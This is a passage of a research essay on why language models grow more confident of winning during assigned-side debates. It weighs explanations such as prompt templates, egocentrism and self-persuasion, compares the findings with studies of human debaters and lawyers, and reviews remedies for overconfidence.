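QwQ-32B's reports rose more than any other model's in the plain self-debates. But when its instructions stated the odds, it filled in the same templates and its reports started and ended at 50.4. o3-mini's reports also ended where they started. Both models may have repeated the 50 in their instructions, but the templates evidently don't always raise the number. Perhaps they raise it only when a model has no definite figure to repeat.

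The rebuttal template also has a section where the debater lists weak points in its own responses, which might lower its confidence. The closing template has no such section, so if the templates caused most of the rise, confidence should increase more at the closing speech than at the rebuttal. The increase at the closing speech was about a point larger in the plain self-debates and in the debates between different models, but it was smaller in the other two versions, so this comparison is weak evidence either way.

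A proper control would run the same debates with neutral templates. Debaters would still defend their side, but they would write a comparison of the two cases that names no winner instead of a "Why We Prevail" section. If the reports then stayed level, the headings would be the cause.

### One speech ahead

At every report, a debater has read one more of its own speeches than of its rival's. The judging rules in the templates could make this extra speech look more valuable than it is, because they count a dropped argument as conceded. The rival has not yet answered the points in that speech, and a careless debater could treat them as dropped.

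A rational debater would allow for the speech its rival is writing at the same moment, but even one that ignored it would not become more confident for that reason alone. To see why, measure confidence in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. This is 0 at 50 percent, and it lets separate pieces of evidence simply add up. Suppose each of the debater's own speeches adds *u* and each of its rival's speeches takes away *v*. After its *n*th speech, the debater has read *n* speeches of its own and *n* − 1 of its rival's, so its confidence is

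*nu* − (*n* − 1)*v* = *u* + (*n* − 1)(*u* − *v*).

If the debater gives both sides' speeches equal weight, *u* equals *v* and its confidence stays at *u* throughout. Being one speech ahead can therefore explain why confidence starts high, but not why it rises. Confidence rises only if the debater also gives its rival's speeches less weight than its own.

The averages in the plain self-debates, 64.1 at the opening and 75.2 at the closing, fit a *u* of about 0.58 and a *v* of about 0.31. A rival's speech would then count a little over half as much as the debater's own, compared with about 70 percent as much in the debates between different models. These figures only describe the averages, and there is no evidence that the models add up speeches this way. For a rational debater, both *u* and *v* would be zero on average.

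### Does confidence rise when nobody has to win?

If a longer transcript were enough to raise the models' confidence, their confidence should also rise in discussions where nobody assigns them a side. It does in some of these discussions, although the studies measure confidence in different ways.

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, had models discuss 131 personal conflicts posted on Reddit. Each model played a character with assigned traits such as age, nationality and political outlook, and rated on a scale from 1 to 5 who was more to blame. The researchers paired characters that disagreed and let them argue until their ratings agreed, for at most five rounds. They told the models in the prompt that they could keep or change their rating and that honesty mattered more than consistency.

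The researchers measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its chosen rating. On average, this rose from roughly 76 percent before the discussion to 99 percent at the end, whether or not the model had changed its rating. An AI judge found that the appeals to logic, emotion and authority generally became slightly weaker over the discussion, so better arguments don't seem to be the reason. A heading like "Why We Prevail" can't be the reason either, because the prompt had none.

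A rating of 3 on this scale means "undecided", and a model can have a 99 percent probability of answering 3. The probability measures how settled the model is on an answer, not how sure it is that the answer is right. It may also have risen because the transcript included the model's earlier ratings, or because many discussions ended as soon as there was agreement.

The models in *CRAwDAD* reported their confidence directly, and some of the increases are easy to justify. When the second model agreed with the first, its confidence was very high even if the first model's had not been. Agreement between two different models is some evidence that they are right. A model that changes its answer may also have encountered a convincing argument.

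It is harder to justify keeping an answer after criticism and losing no confidence in it. The other model in *CRAwDAD* was free to agree, so its objection was evidence against the answer, whereas an opponent with an assigned side would have objected whatever it thought. The models in *CRAwDAD* therefore had a better reason to lower their confidence than Prasad and Nguyen's debaters did, but on average they didn't. The experimenters had told the first speaker to be confident, because models in early trials had doubted their answers at length, and this instruction may be partly responsible.

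A newer model's confidence also seems to carry over from one round to the next. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, had three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat judge whether a piece of evidence supported a claim, first separately and then after reading each other's arguments. Their confidence in the second round correlated at 0.69 with their confidence in the first, but at only 0.10 with whether they were right. When they were at least 90 percent confident, they were right only about 58 percent of the time.

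These correlations suggest that the second-round figure depended little on a fresh look at the arguments. They don't show that confidence rose, because they would be the same if every copy had gained or lost ten points. The second-round arguments also added little new content, with the typical one scoring 0.07 on a scale where 0 means none.

However, a longer transcript doesn't always raise confidence. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* showed this with three models that each built only on its own answers. Confidence rose in *Synthetic Socratic Debates* and *CRAwDAD*, where the models had opponents, so debating an opponent may matter more than the length of the transcript. Differences between the models and the measures could also explain the contrast.

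The debaters' preference for their own text might grow as they write more of it, which would raise the reports without any change in how they judge the opponent. Nobody appears to have tested whether three speeches produce a stronger preference than one.

### Do high reports feed on themselves?

Another possible cause is entrenchment, the tendency of high beliefs to rise and low ones to fall. *Martingale Score* measures it by fitting a line to changes in belief against starting belief. The slope of that line is the score, and it should be zero for a rational reasoner. If the score is 0.1 and two beliefs start 20 points apart, the gap between them will widen by 2 points on average.

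The researchers tested six models on forecasting questions, contested opinions from Reddit and decisions about which scientific papers to accept. GPT-4o rated how strongly each step of the models' reasoning supported a position. The entrenchment score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject when a model reasoned alone, and in 41 of 54 when it debated a copy of itself. Only 15 of those 41 scores were statistically distinguishable from zero, and none of the 15 came from the forecasting questions, where most debate scores were slightly negative. Entrenchment in debate therefore seems to depend on the subject. Policy motions are probably closer to the contested opinions, where 17 of 18 debate scores were positive.

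Prasad and Nguyen don't report this score, but their averages and standard deviations limit what it could be. If *m* is the slope from the opening report to the closing one, then

variance of closing reports = (1 + 2*m*) × variance of opening reports + variance of the changes.

Entrenchment should widen the gap between high and low reports. In the plain self-debates, however, the standard deviation barely changed, from 15.3 points at the opening to 15.4 at the closing. Because the variance of the changes can't be negative, *m* can be at most about 0.01. In the "exactly 50 percent" and public-bet versions the spread shrank, so *m* must be negative. The spread grew in the debates between different models, but differences in how much each model's reports rose account for nearly all of it.

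Debaters who opened high didn't tend to rise more than those who opened low. The ceiling of 100 may hide some entrenchment, since a debater at 90 has little room to rise. But Gemini 2.0 Flash opened below 50 on average in all three kinds of self-debate, and its average rose each time, whereas entrenchment would have lowered it.

The result depends on which belief we measure. If we converted each report into a chance that the Proposition wins, Proposition debaters would mostly start above 50 and rise, while Opposition debaters would mostly start below 50 and fall, so the score would probably be clearly positive. Both calculations are legitimate, and together they suggest that a debater's assigned side predicts which way its forecast moves much better than its initial confidence does. This looks more like a steady pull towards the assigned side than a first impression that reinforces itself.

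### When criticism lowers confidence too much

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* found that language models can lose too much confidence when criticized. In the city-latitude test, the researchers told Gemma 3 12B how accurate the supposed second model was, then compared Gemma's confidence in its first choice with the confidence given by Bayes's rule.

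When the model advising Gemma disagreed and Gemma couldn't see its own first answer, Gemma's confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as it should have and ended up 30 points too low on average. If Gemma was 80 percent confident and an adviser with 70 percent accuracy disagreed, its confidence should fall to about 63 percent, but an overreaction of that size would take it to about 36 percent. Gemma even gave weight to advisers with 50 percent accuracy, which is no better than guessing on a two-way choice. It changed its answer more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 77 percent. GPT-4o also overreacted to disagreement.

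A larger model from the same family, Gemma 3 27B, became 17.1 points more confident in the plain self-debates. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this.

Debaters can always see their own earlier speeches. When Gemma could see its first answer, it ended up about 9 points overconfident after disagreement instead of 30 points underconfident, and it changed its answer in 39 percent of cases instead of 85. This condition is closer to a debate, and it removes much of the conflict between the two results. But disagreement still lowered Gemma's confidence, though by less than it should have. Seeing their own speeches can therefore explain why debaters respond weakly to criticism, but not, by itself, why they became more confident.

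The source of the objection also matters. Gemma's adviser supposedly had a known accuracy and could have agreed, so its disagreement was a reason for doubt. The debaters' opponents had to disagree. A model could therefore reasonably lose confidence when the adviser objects and hold steady when an opponent does. This means the difference between the experiments isn't in itself a contradiction, but an opponent's objection still doesn't justify a rise in confidence.

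Finally, Gemma had no side to defend. It read the other answer and chose again without writing a reply, whereas each debater wrote a full attack on its opponent's case before reporting its confidence again. Writing a defence may lead a debater to count an objection as another point it has won. The models in *CRAwDAD* that kept their answers also wrote a defence first, and their confidence did not fall. The models in Geng and colleagues' experiment also argued for a view and still often moved towards their opponent's, but unlike the debaters, they were free to concede.

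### Which explanations survive

A longer transcript may contribute to the rise, but there is no good evidence that length alone is enough to cause it. Being one speech ahead doesn't explain the rise, and neither does a general inability to respond to criticism. The reports also poorly fit the idea that models become more entrenched when they start out more confident.

The most plausible remaining explanations are that debaters give their opponent's speeches too little weight, and that writing the case for their own victory raises the confidence they report next. Prasad and Nguyen's data can't separate the two, because between reports each debater both reads its opponent's latest speech and writes a reply.

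Experimenters could separate these explanations by asking for an extra report each round, after the debater has read its opponent's speech but before it starts writing its reply. If the average stayed level then and rose only after the reply, writing would be the cause, and the neutral templates could show how much of the effect comes from the headings. If the average rose as soon as the debater had read the speech, the debater would be misjudging what it reads, either because it gives the speech too little weight or because it had expected a better one.

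## Do human debaters and advocates do the same?

People randomly assigned to defend a side also come to think that side is more likely to win. But in the human study closest to the model debates, the effect was small, appeared before anyone had spoken, and stayed about the same during the debate.

### Tournaments that assign sides at random

In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. In each debate, two teams of two argue for the motion and two argue against it. The organisers assign sides at random, and the debaters have 15 minutes to prepare and may not do any research. In one debate, the teams argued over whether to regret the EU's introduction of freedom of movement.

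The debaters filled in one survey just before the first speech and another right after the hour-long debate, before they heard the result. Both surveys asked for the probability of a factual statement that would help one side if true, and had the debaters divide money between a neutral charity and one whose cause matched a side of the motion. The surveys also asked how likely Proposition teams were to win at least half of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. The researchers scored the probabilities with a quadratic rule, and a better score meant a better chance of a cash prize.

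The question about other rooms measures a debater's confidence in the case rather than in herself, because thinking she is brilliant gives her no reason to expect strangers on her side to win. Both sides answer the same question about the Proposition, so a habit of giving high numbers to whatever a question names would cancel out in the comparison. Because sides were assigned at random, the two sides' answers should be the same on average if the assigned side had no effect. The table shows how much more the Proposition debaters favoured the Proposition than the Opposition debaters did.

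| Measure | Gap before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence, all four tournaments | 5.9 points | Not measured at two of them |
| Confidence, the two online tournaments | 6.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Charity (nine possible allocations) | 0.10 of a step | 0.20 of a step |

All of these gaps are statistically significant except the charity gap before the debate. A confidence gap of 5.9 points means the two sides' estimates of their own side's chances add up to about 106 percent, an excess of 3 points per debater. The opening reports in the plain self-debates added up to 128 percent, but those also included each model's opinion of its own speech.

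More money did not remove the effect. The prize at the online tournaments was sometimes 5 euros and sometimes 50. The confidence gap was about 9 points with the small prize and 5 with the large one, a difference that could easily be chance, and the gap in factual beliefs didn't shrink at all. Simmons and Massey (2012), in *Is Optimism Real?*, found that American football fans also stayed too optimistic about their own team when a correct prediction was worth $50 instead of $5, though those fans had chosen their team.

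Debaters with more than the median years of experience had a gap of about 4 points in factual beliefs, compared with 10 for the others, but their confidence gap was no smaller. The tournament's adjudicators, who were also experienced in debating, predicted a confidence gap of 7.7 points at the online events, close to the actual gap of 7.2. The debating community therefore seems to have this bias despite knowing about it.

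### Did confidence rise during the debate?

In the online tournaments, the confidence gap was 6.9 points before the debate and 7.9 after. The overall pre-debate gap of 5.9 points isn't limited to those tournaments, so comparing it with 7.9 overstates the growth. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate the change at 1.1 points with a standard error of 1.2, which is compatible with anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 3.5. Because the gap combines both sides, the estimate is about half a point per debater, compared with a rise of 11.1 points per model in the plain self-debates.

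By the end of the debate, both sides had slightly lowered their estimates of the Proposition's chances, Proposition debaters by about 1 point and Opposition debaters by about 2. People might shift this way if they had heard the same speeches and found the Opposition's case better than expected. The models on both sides, by contrast, raised their estimates of their own chances.

The human debaters evidently listened, since on average they could list 2.8 arguments for the other side before the debate and 3.5 after it. Differences in factual belief between debaters of different politics also shrank, from 4.6 points to 1.4. The gap between the assigned sides did not shrink in the same way, perhaps because the debaters spent the hour defending those sides and often had to argue against their own politics. Ideal reasoners would have closed both gaps, so the human debaters also fell short, but the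 gap between their assigned sides stayed about the same, while the models moved further apart.

The timing of the surveys strengthens the contrast. The human debaters first answered before giving any speech, while the models first answered after writing their openings. If giving a speech raises confidence, the human survey was more likely to show a rise.

The difference in questions weakens the comparison more than the timing strengthens it. A debater may think her own speech won the round without changing her mind about how strangers in other rooms will do. The study therefore shows that people's confidence in their assigned case stayed about level, but not whether their confidence in their own victory did. A direct comparison would require human debaters to forecast the result of their own round after every speech.

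### College debaters who forecast their own rounds

Meer and Van Wesep (2007), in *A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance*, compared US college debaters' predictions of success in their own rounds with the results. Prasad and Nguyen cite an average forecast of 65.00 percent from this study, with a standard deviation of 35.10 points. They conclude that people and models are about equally overconfident on average, but that models are "much more consistently overconfident".

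The averages are indeed close, assuming that the debaters in the sample won about half their rounds. The claim about consistency is much weaker, because a wide spread of forecasts doesn't show that the overconfidence itself varies. College debaters meet strong teams and weak ones, and they often know which they are facing. Suppose a debater meets weak rivals in four rounds out of seven and strong ones in the other three:

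| Rival | Share of rounds | True chance | Forecast | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 4/7 | 80 | 95 | 15 |
| Strong | 3/7 | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Average | | 50 | 65 | 15 |

Her forecasts average 65 with a standard deviation of about 35, almost exactly the same as the human figures, yet she is overconfident by 15 points in every round.

Self-debates are a poor comparison for the opposite reason. A model debating a copy of itself always faces an equal, so its forecasts have little reason to vary. Debates between different models are a fairer comparison, and the standard deviation of the forecasts in them was 7.9 points at the opening and 10.1 at the closing. The opening figure is understandably low because the debaters had not yet read their rivals' speeches. By the closing, good forecasters would have split into those who thought they were ahead and those who thought they were behind, but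 the models hardly split this way.

Prasad and Nguyen are right that the models' reports varied less than people's, and the closing reports suggest that the models adjusted too little for their opponents. Testing whether their *overconfidence* is also more consistent would require comparing forecasts with results against rivals of known strength, but Prasad and Nguyen had only the verdicts of an unreliable jury. Meer and Van Wesep, who did have results to compare with, found that human debaters remained overconfident as they gained experience, though their predictions became more accurate.

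Chess players overestimate their strength even though they have no assigned position to defend and their ratings give them a precise public measure of it. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* surveyed 3,388 tournament players with an average of 18.8 years of experience, who put their ability 89 points above their actual Elo rating. The Elo formula predicts scores from the difference between two players' ratings, and a player with an 89-point advantage should score about 62.5 percent, counting draws as half. If two equally rated players both overrated themselves by that much, the scores they expected would add up to about 125 percent.

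### Advocates who read the same file

In a debate, each side knows something the other doesn't, which can justify some disagreement. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, removed this difference by giving 98 business students the same 27 pages about a $100,000 lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Half played the plaintiff and half the defendant, and all knew that the other party and a judge had received the same file. Before negotiating, they predicted the judge's award, with a reward for coming close.

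In the pairs that received no further help, plaintiffs predicted an award $21,783 higher than defendants did, on average. The actual award was $30,560. The gap was much smaller in the other pairs, who first listed the weaknesses in their own case. Each party paid $5,000 in simulated legal fees for every five minutes without a settlement. Across all pairs, predictions differed by $6,562 among those who settled and by $41,800 among those who did not.

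*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) reports an earlier experiment with the same kind of dispute, in which some participants learned their role before reading the file and others only afterwards. Those who knew their role while reading disagreed more. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) therefore attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information.

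That experiment would be easy to repeat with a model, and the result would be unusually clear. Most language models process text in order, so an instruction placed after the transcript can't change how the model first processes the speeches, though it can change how the model interprets them when it answers. If two fresh copies disagreed just as much when they were told their sides after the transcript as when they were told before it, biased reading could not be the main cause.

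*Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) comes closest to the neutral-reader test missing from the model experiments. In a classroom exercise, 391 law students argued a mock Supreme Court case on insider trading in groups of three. They were randomly assigned to represent the petitioner, represent the respondent or play the judge. Afterwards, 50 percent of the petitioner's lawyers predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with 20 percent of the respondent's lawyers and 40 percent of the judges. The judges' percentage was close enough to the midpoint between the two sides' percentages that the data don't show one side to be more biased than the other.

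In most of the classes, students had known their role for only about 40 minutes. In one class they had known it for five days, and their bias was about the same size. Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, studied students in moot court contests, who according to Spamann had typically spent more than 30 hours on the case. These students also overwhelmingly thought the law favoured their assigned side. So the human bias seems to form quickly and then stop growing, much as it did at the debating tournaments. But Spamann's comparison between classes was not randomised, and samples of this size could have missed a moderate difference.

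Spamann also reminded some students that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers, but this made no detectable difference. He points out that a gap of 30 percentage points could arise even if 70 percent of the students were unbiased, so the average alone doesn't show whether a role shifts everyone's answers slightly or only a minority's by a lot.

Practising lawyers show overconfidence too. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked 481 US attorneys how likely they were to achieve a minimum goal in a case set for trial. Compared with the eventual outcomes, their estimates were too high. This is weaker evidence about assigned sides, because lawyers have some choice of clients and cases.

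### Persuading oneself in order to persuade others

One explanation, from William von Hippel and Robert Trivers, is that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. Someone who believes her own case doesn't have to hide doubts, so she shows fewer signs of them. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested this by telling half of their participants, after a difficult task, that they could earn money by convincing others they had done well. Those participants privately became more confident that they had. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found the same effect. They also found that people who expected to persuade others looked for information in ways likely to bring them good news, and that the added confidence made them more persuasive.

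It is less clear whether self-persuasion helps debaters and advocates perform better. At the tournaments, debaters whose beliefs happened to match their side received slightly higher scores, but the difference was only marginally significant. In the moot courts, writing instructors gave lower marks to the more overconfident students. That could mean overconfidence makes people worse advocates, or just that weaker students misjudge their case.

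A language model has no nervous voice to control, but training could still produce a similar kind of self-persuasion if it rewarded convincing text and models wrote more convincingly about what they believed. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* found that models do write more convincingly when they argue for their own beliefs. Self-persuasion might therefore help a model, but the result doesn't show that models change their beliefs to gain that advantage.

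If models persuade themselves as people do, their confidence should rise as soon as they learn their side. Prasad and Nguyen can't show whether it does, because they first asked for confidence ratings after the opening speech. Self-persuasion would also make the belief sincere, so public and private bets should be about equally high. They were, but a habit of answering 70 would produce the same result.

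Schwardmann and colleagues traced part of the effect in humans to lopsided preparation, but this does not easily explain why the models' confidence rises during the debate. After 15 minutes of preparation, human debaters had almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and this imbalance accounted for an estimated 44 percent of the confidence gap. In the model debates, the relative imbalance shrinks from one speech against none at the first report to three against two at the last. If the same explanation applied to the models, their confidence should have fallen.

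### Weighing one's own strengths more than the rival's

The other main explanation, *egocentrism*, needs no wish to persuade. People who estimate their chance of winning think mostly about how good they are and too little about how good their rival is. Windschitl, Rose and colleagues (2008), in *Are People Excessive or Judicious in Their Egocentrism?*, express this with a formula from earlier work on probability judgements. Let *A* be one's own estimated strength, *B* the rival's, and *K* a general standard of what counts as strong. The judged chance of winning is

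λ × *A*/(*A* + *B*) + (1 − λ) × *A*/(*A* + *K*).

The first part compares the two rivals, and the second compares oneself with the general standard. Someone with λ = 1 considers only the real contest, and someone with λ = 0 ignores the rival.

Suppose two people each expect to answer 8 questions in an easy quiz, *K* is 5, and λ is one half. Each estimates a 56 percent chance of winning. In a hard quiz where both expect to answer 2, each estimates 39 percent. Egocentrism therefore makes both rivals too confident when the task is easy and too pessimistic when it is hard, and experiments with trivia contests have found this pattern. It may be reasonable for people to rely more on what they know about themselves, since they know less about a stranger, but Windschitl and colleagues found that people generally relied on it too much.

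The formula implies a lot of egocentrism in the plain self-debates. If a debater rates the two cases as equal, the first comparison gives 50 percent and the second can't exceed 100. An average closing report of 75.2 then requires λ to be below one half, so the debater's general sense of being strong would have to carry more weight than the comparison with its actual rival. The run in which Prasad and Nguyen described the rival as highly skilled also fits, because the description barely changed the opening reports. DeepSeek's chat model fits less well, since its opening reports depended heavily on the rival.

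The rise is again hard to explain, at least with the more reasonable kind of egocentrism. As a debater reads more of its rival's case, it should give its rival more weight and move towards 50. The formula produces a rise only if the debater keeps neglecting its rival while its own case seems to get stronger with every speech. That is possible, but the estimate that debaters give a rival's speech a little over half the weight of their own was calculated from the rise, so it isn't independent evidence for egocentrism.

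A debate that is hard for both sides would be a better test. The experimenters could limit speeches to 30 words, or require a language the models know poorly. Egocentrism predicts that both sides would then report less than 50. Self-persuasion predicts that both would still report more than 50. If the models report a number out of habit, it would not change.

### Why 65 and 64 may have little in common

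The college debaters' average confidence of 65 percent is within a point of the models' 64.1 percent in the plain self-debates, but the two may exceed 50 percent for quite different reasons. If being assigned a side swayed the college debaters about as much as it swayed those at the international tournaments, it would account for only about 3 of their 15 extra points. The rest would have to come from something else, such as a high opinion of their own skill. For the models, a preference for their own text could account for all 14 extra points.

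If models are imitating the advocates in their training data, they could reproduce the writers' confidence without any of the processes that produced it. The human figure would then help explain the models' figure, but only because the models had copied human confidence.

The match also depends on which models Prasad and Nguyen chose. In the plain self-debates, the three reasoning models started with much higher confidence than the other seven, so a different mix of the two kinds would have moved the overall average away from 65.

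## What lowers the reports, and does lower mean more accurate?

The simplest way to lower the reports is to subtract the same number of points from each. Subtracting 25 points from every closing report in the plain self-debates would bring the average down to about 50, but it wouldn't change the gap between a losing debater's report and its opponent's. To make the reports more accurate, a remedy has to lower them more for losing debaters than for winning ones.

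The quadratic scoring rule, which penalizes a forecaster by the square of its miss, separates the two effects. Let *e* be the pair's average excess over 50, and let *g* be the winner's report minus the loser's. The average penalty per debater is then

(*e*² + (50 − *g*/2)²)/100 tokens.

A remedy can reduce the penalty by bringing *e* closer to zero or by widening *g*, but measuring *g* requires a verdict. The table shows what four pairs of debaters would earn out of 100 tokens if each pair gave the same reports in every debate.

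| Winner reports | Loser reports | Excess *e* | Gap *g* | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 75 | 25 | 0 | 68.75 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| 85 | 65 | 25 | 20 | 77.75 |
| 60 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 84 |

Two debaters who always report 50 have no excess, but their reports are useless for judging who is winning. Reports of 85 and 65 are badly overconfident but more useful. They are also easy to correct, since subtracting 25 from each gives 60 and 40, whereas no correction can turn two reports of 50 into a forecast of who will win.

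### The four prompts in the debate study

Prasad and Nguyen tried four changes to the instructions in self-debates: stating the exact odds, asking each debater to consider why its opponent could win, using a published method for making a model change perspective, and describing the opponent as highly skilled.

| Version | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-debate | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 11.1 |
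| Exact odds | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 7.1 |
| Why the opponent could win | 67.0 | 68.2 | 70.1 | 3.1 |
| Change of perspective | 71.0 | 74.4 | 76.7 | 5.7 |
| Highly skilled rival | 63.9 | 67.5 | 70.6 | 6.7 |

Stating the odds lowered the reports most, but it did so by giving the debater the answer. Outside self-debates, people usually don't know the odds. o3-mini's closing reports were all 50, so they had no excess, but they also gave no information about who was winning.

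Asking debaters why their opponent could win produced the smallest rise in confidence, which Prasad and Nguyen call a marked improvement. But the debaters also started about 3 points higher than in the plain self-debates. Gemini 2.0 Flash accounted for over half of that difference, and the other nine models started only about 1.4 points higher on average. Over all three rounds, the debaters' average excess confidence was 18.4 points with the prompt and 19.5 without it, so the prompt reduced the rise in confidence much more than the average level.

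The closing average fell by about 5 points, and seven of the ten models closed lower than before. But if each model counts as one observation, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 11 points to no fall. The prompt's wording may have limited the effect, because debaters had to think through "why you will win" but only why their opponent "could win". A fairer prompt would use "could" for both.

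The change-of-perspective prompt made the debaters report more confidence in every round than they did in the plain self-debates, so by that measure it made the problem worse. Prasad and Nguyen count the prompt as a partial success because confidence rose less during the debate, but it rose less only because it started 7 points higher.

Describing the rival as highly skilled lowered the closing average by almost 5 points. About two thirds of that drop came from Gemma 3 27B, whose closing average fell from 85.8 to 53.3. The other nine models' closing averages fell by only about 2 points on average. The description was also false, so it would be a poor basis for accurate forecasts even if every model used it.

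Nobody has checked any of these prompts against actual wins. Prasad and Nguyen's jury judged only the debates between different models, so *g* is unknown for all four prompts. One prompt made DeepSeek's chat model more confident and less able to signal that it was losing. In the plain self-debates, the model's closing reports averaged 61.7. When it had to consider why its opponent could win, they averaged 69.6 and varied less, with a standard deviation of 1.4. Those last two figures fit eleven reports of 70 and one of 65. Six of the twelve copies must have lost, so at least five losing copies would have reported 70.

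### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

The human remedy closest to that prompt looks far more successful at first. In the mock lawsuit over the motorcycle collision, Babcock and colleagues asked half of the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before predicting the judge's award. In those pairs, plaintiffs' predictions exceeded defendants' by $4,676 on average, compared with $21,783 in the other pairs. They also settled more often, 96 percent of the time compared with 65 percent, and their average legal costs were about half as high.

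But a smaller average gap could mean that the two parties agreed more closely, or that their disagreements went in both directions and cancelled out. The published standard errors suggest the second explanation. They imply that the gap's standard deviation across pairs was about $20,000 without the exercise and $29,000 with it. Combined with the average gaps, these give a typical (root-mean-square) gap of just under $30,000 in both groups. Parties who did the exercise disagreed by about as much as those who didn't, but the plaintiff's prediction was no longer usually the higher one.

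This may be enough for settling lawsuits, but it isn't evidence of better forecasts, and Babcock and colleagues don't report how close each side came to the actual award. The equivalent in a debate would be two reports that add up to 100 on average but predict the winner no better than before.

Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues did check a similar exercise against results. They asked 212 of their 481 lawyers to give reasons why they might miss their goal before estimating their chance of reaching it. Average confidence was 64.3 percent with or without the exercise, and about 57 percent of all the lawyers reached their goals. The exercise didn't correct overconfidence, and it seemed to help only lawyers who gave themselves less than a 45 percent chance. Those lawyers were too pessimistic without it and about right with it.

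The difference between the two studies might come from the instructions. Babcock and colleagues also told participants which way they were likely to be wrong, warning plaintiffs that awards are often lower than they expect and defendants that awards are often higher. A warning alone had not worked in their earlier research, because people expected the other party to be biased and thought themselves immune. Perhaps people need both the warning and the list. Students who have just received a role may also change their minds more easily than lawyers with real clients.

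*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) comes closer to the models' situation and has real outcomes. It asked AI agents to estimate whether a finished coding task had succeeded. In one version, it told them to search actively for bugs and failures first. This reduced the expected calibration error from 42 to 30 points for a GPT model and from 37 to 24 for a Claude model.

The study also measured how often a successful attempt received a higher estimate than a failed one, where guessing would give 50 percent. Claude improved from 55 to 64 percent and a Gemini model from 51 to 57, but GPT stayed at about 55. GPT's estimates became better calibrated but not much better at distinguishing successful attempts from failed ones. Searching for bugs also raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52.

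An agent that searches for bugs may find one, which gives it new evidence, but a debater that thinks about why it might lose can only reread the same speeches. If the prompt works in debates, it should work best when there is a specific flaw to find, such as an argument the debater never answered.

### Presenting a model's text as someone else's

To counter models' preference for their own text, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose starting a new conversation after a model answers, presenting the answer as part of the user's message, and asking the model how likely it is to be correct. This requires no training, and it also improved the calibration of GPT-5.2.

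Much of the improvement could come from a general drop in confidence. Only a quarter of the answers were right, and average confidence was well above 25 percent even when the answers were presented as the user's, so lowering every number would have improved the score. For stated percentages, the calibration error fell by 17.9 points, almost exactly as much as confidence did, which is what a uniform drop would produce. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found no clear separation between the models' confidence in right and wrong answers.

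Presenting an answer as the user's may also make the models' confidence more accurate. The models were up to 60 percent confident in some wrong answers presented as their own, but their confidence was near zero when the same answers were presented as the user's.

An experimenter could put both sides' debate speeches into one user message, remind the model which side it represents, and ask for its chance of winning. If only one side's speeches appeared as the user's, a model that tends to agree with users might favour that side. The method would count as a remedy if the reported chances fell more for losers than for winners. An equal drop could be achieved by subtracting a constant from every report.

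### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Training can give a model information about its past performance that no prompt provides. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten fairly small open models on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering, each model had to predict the probability it would give to the correct option. The test questions came from topics left out of training.

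Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the predictions that researchers read from the models' internal activity had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. The comparison isn't exact because the two methods differ, but the improvement is still large, and it appeared in every model and on every set of questions.

But the trained models had learned two different things. On questions close to the training data, their confidence followed their accuracy. On more distant questions, it followed the consistency of their answers, which Yax and colleagues define as

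1 − *H*/log *M*,

where *M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Consistency is 0 if every option is equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. Suppose a model gives 97 percent to a wrong option and 1 percent to each of the other three. Its accuracy on that question is 1 percent, but its consistency is about 0.88. A model that uses consistency as a guide will be very confident in this answer.

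After Qwen3.5-9B was trained on medical questions, its confidence on new medical topics correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. After it was trained on arithmetic, its confidence on a new but very similar kind of arithmetic correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Across all the models trained on arithmetic, confidence went back to following consistency when the questions were about science or medicine. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect, from the inside, errors it makes consistently.

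Training on debate results would probably remove the average overconfidence, even on new motions. Half of all debaters lose whatever the motion, so a model could learn to report about 50 on average without learning to judge a debate. Teaching it to recognise a losing position would be harder. If two copies of a model argue opposite sides and each consistently judges its own side to be ahead, a signal based on consistency will make both confident.

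A trained debater should therefore be tested with motions, opponents and judges that were absent from its training, because on familiar motions it might have learned only which side usually wins. Its reports would have to separate winners from losers in these new debates, including those it consistently misjudges. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) already trains models to state calibrated confidence, but in groups that deliberate. Yax and colleagues' models answered factual questions without written reasoning, so the results may not apply to debates or to much larger models.

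### An experiment that would settle it

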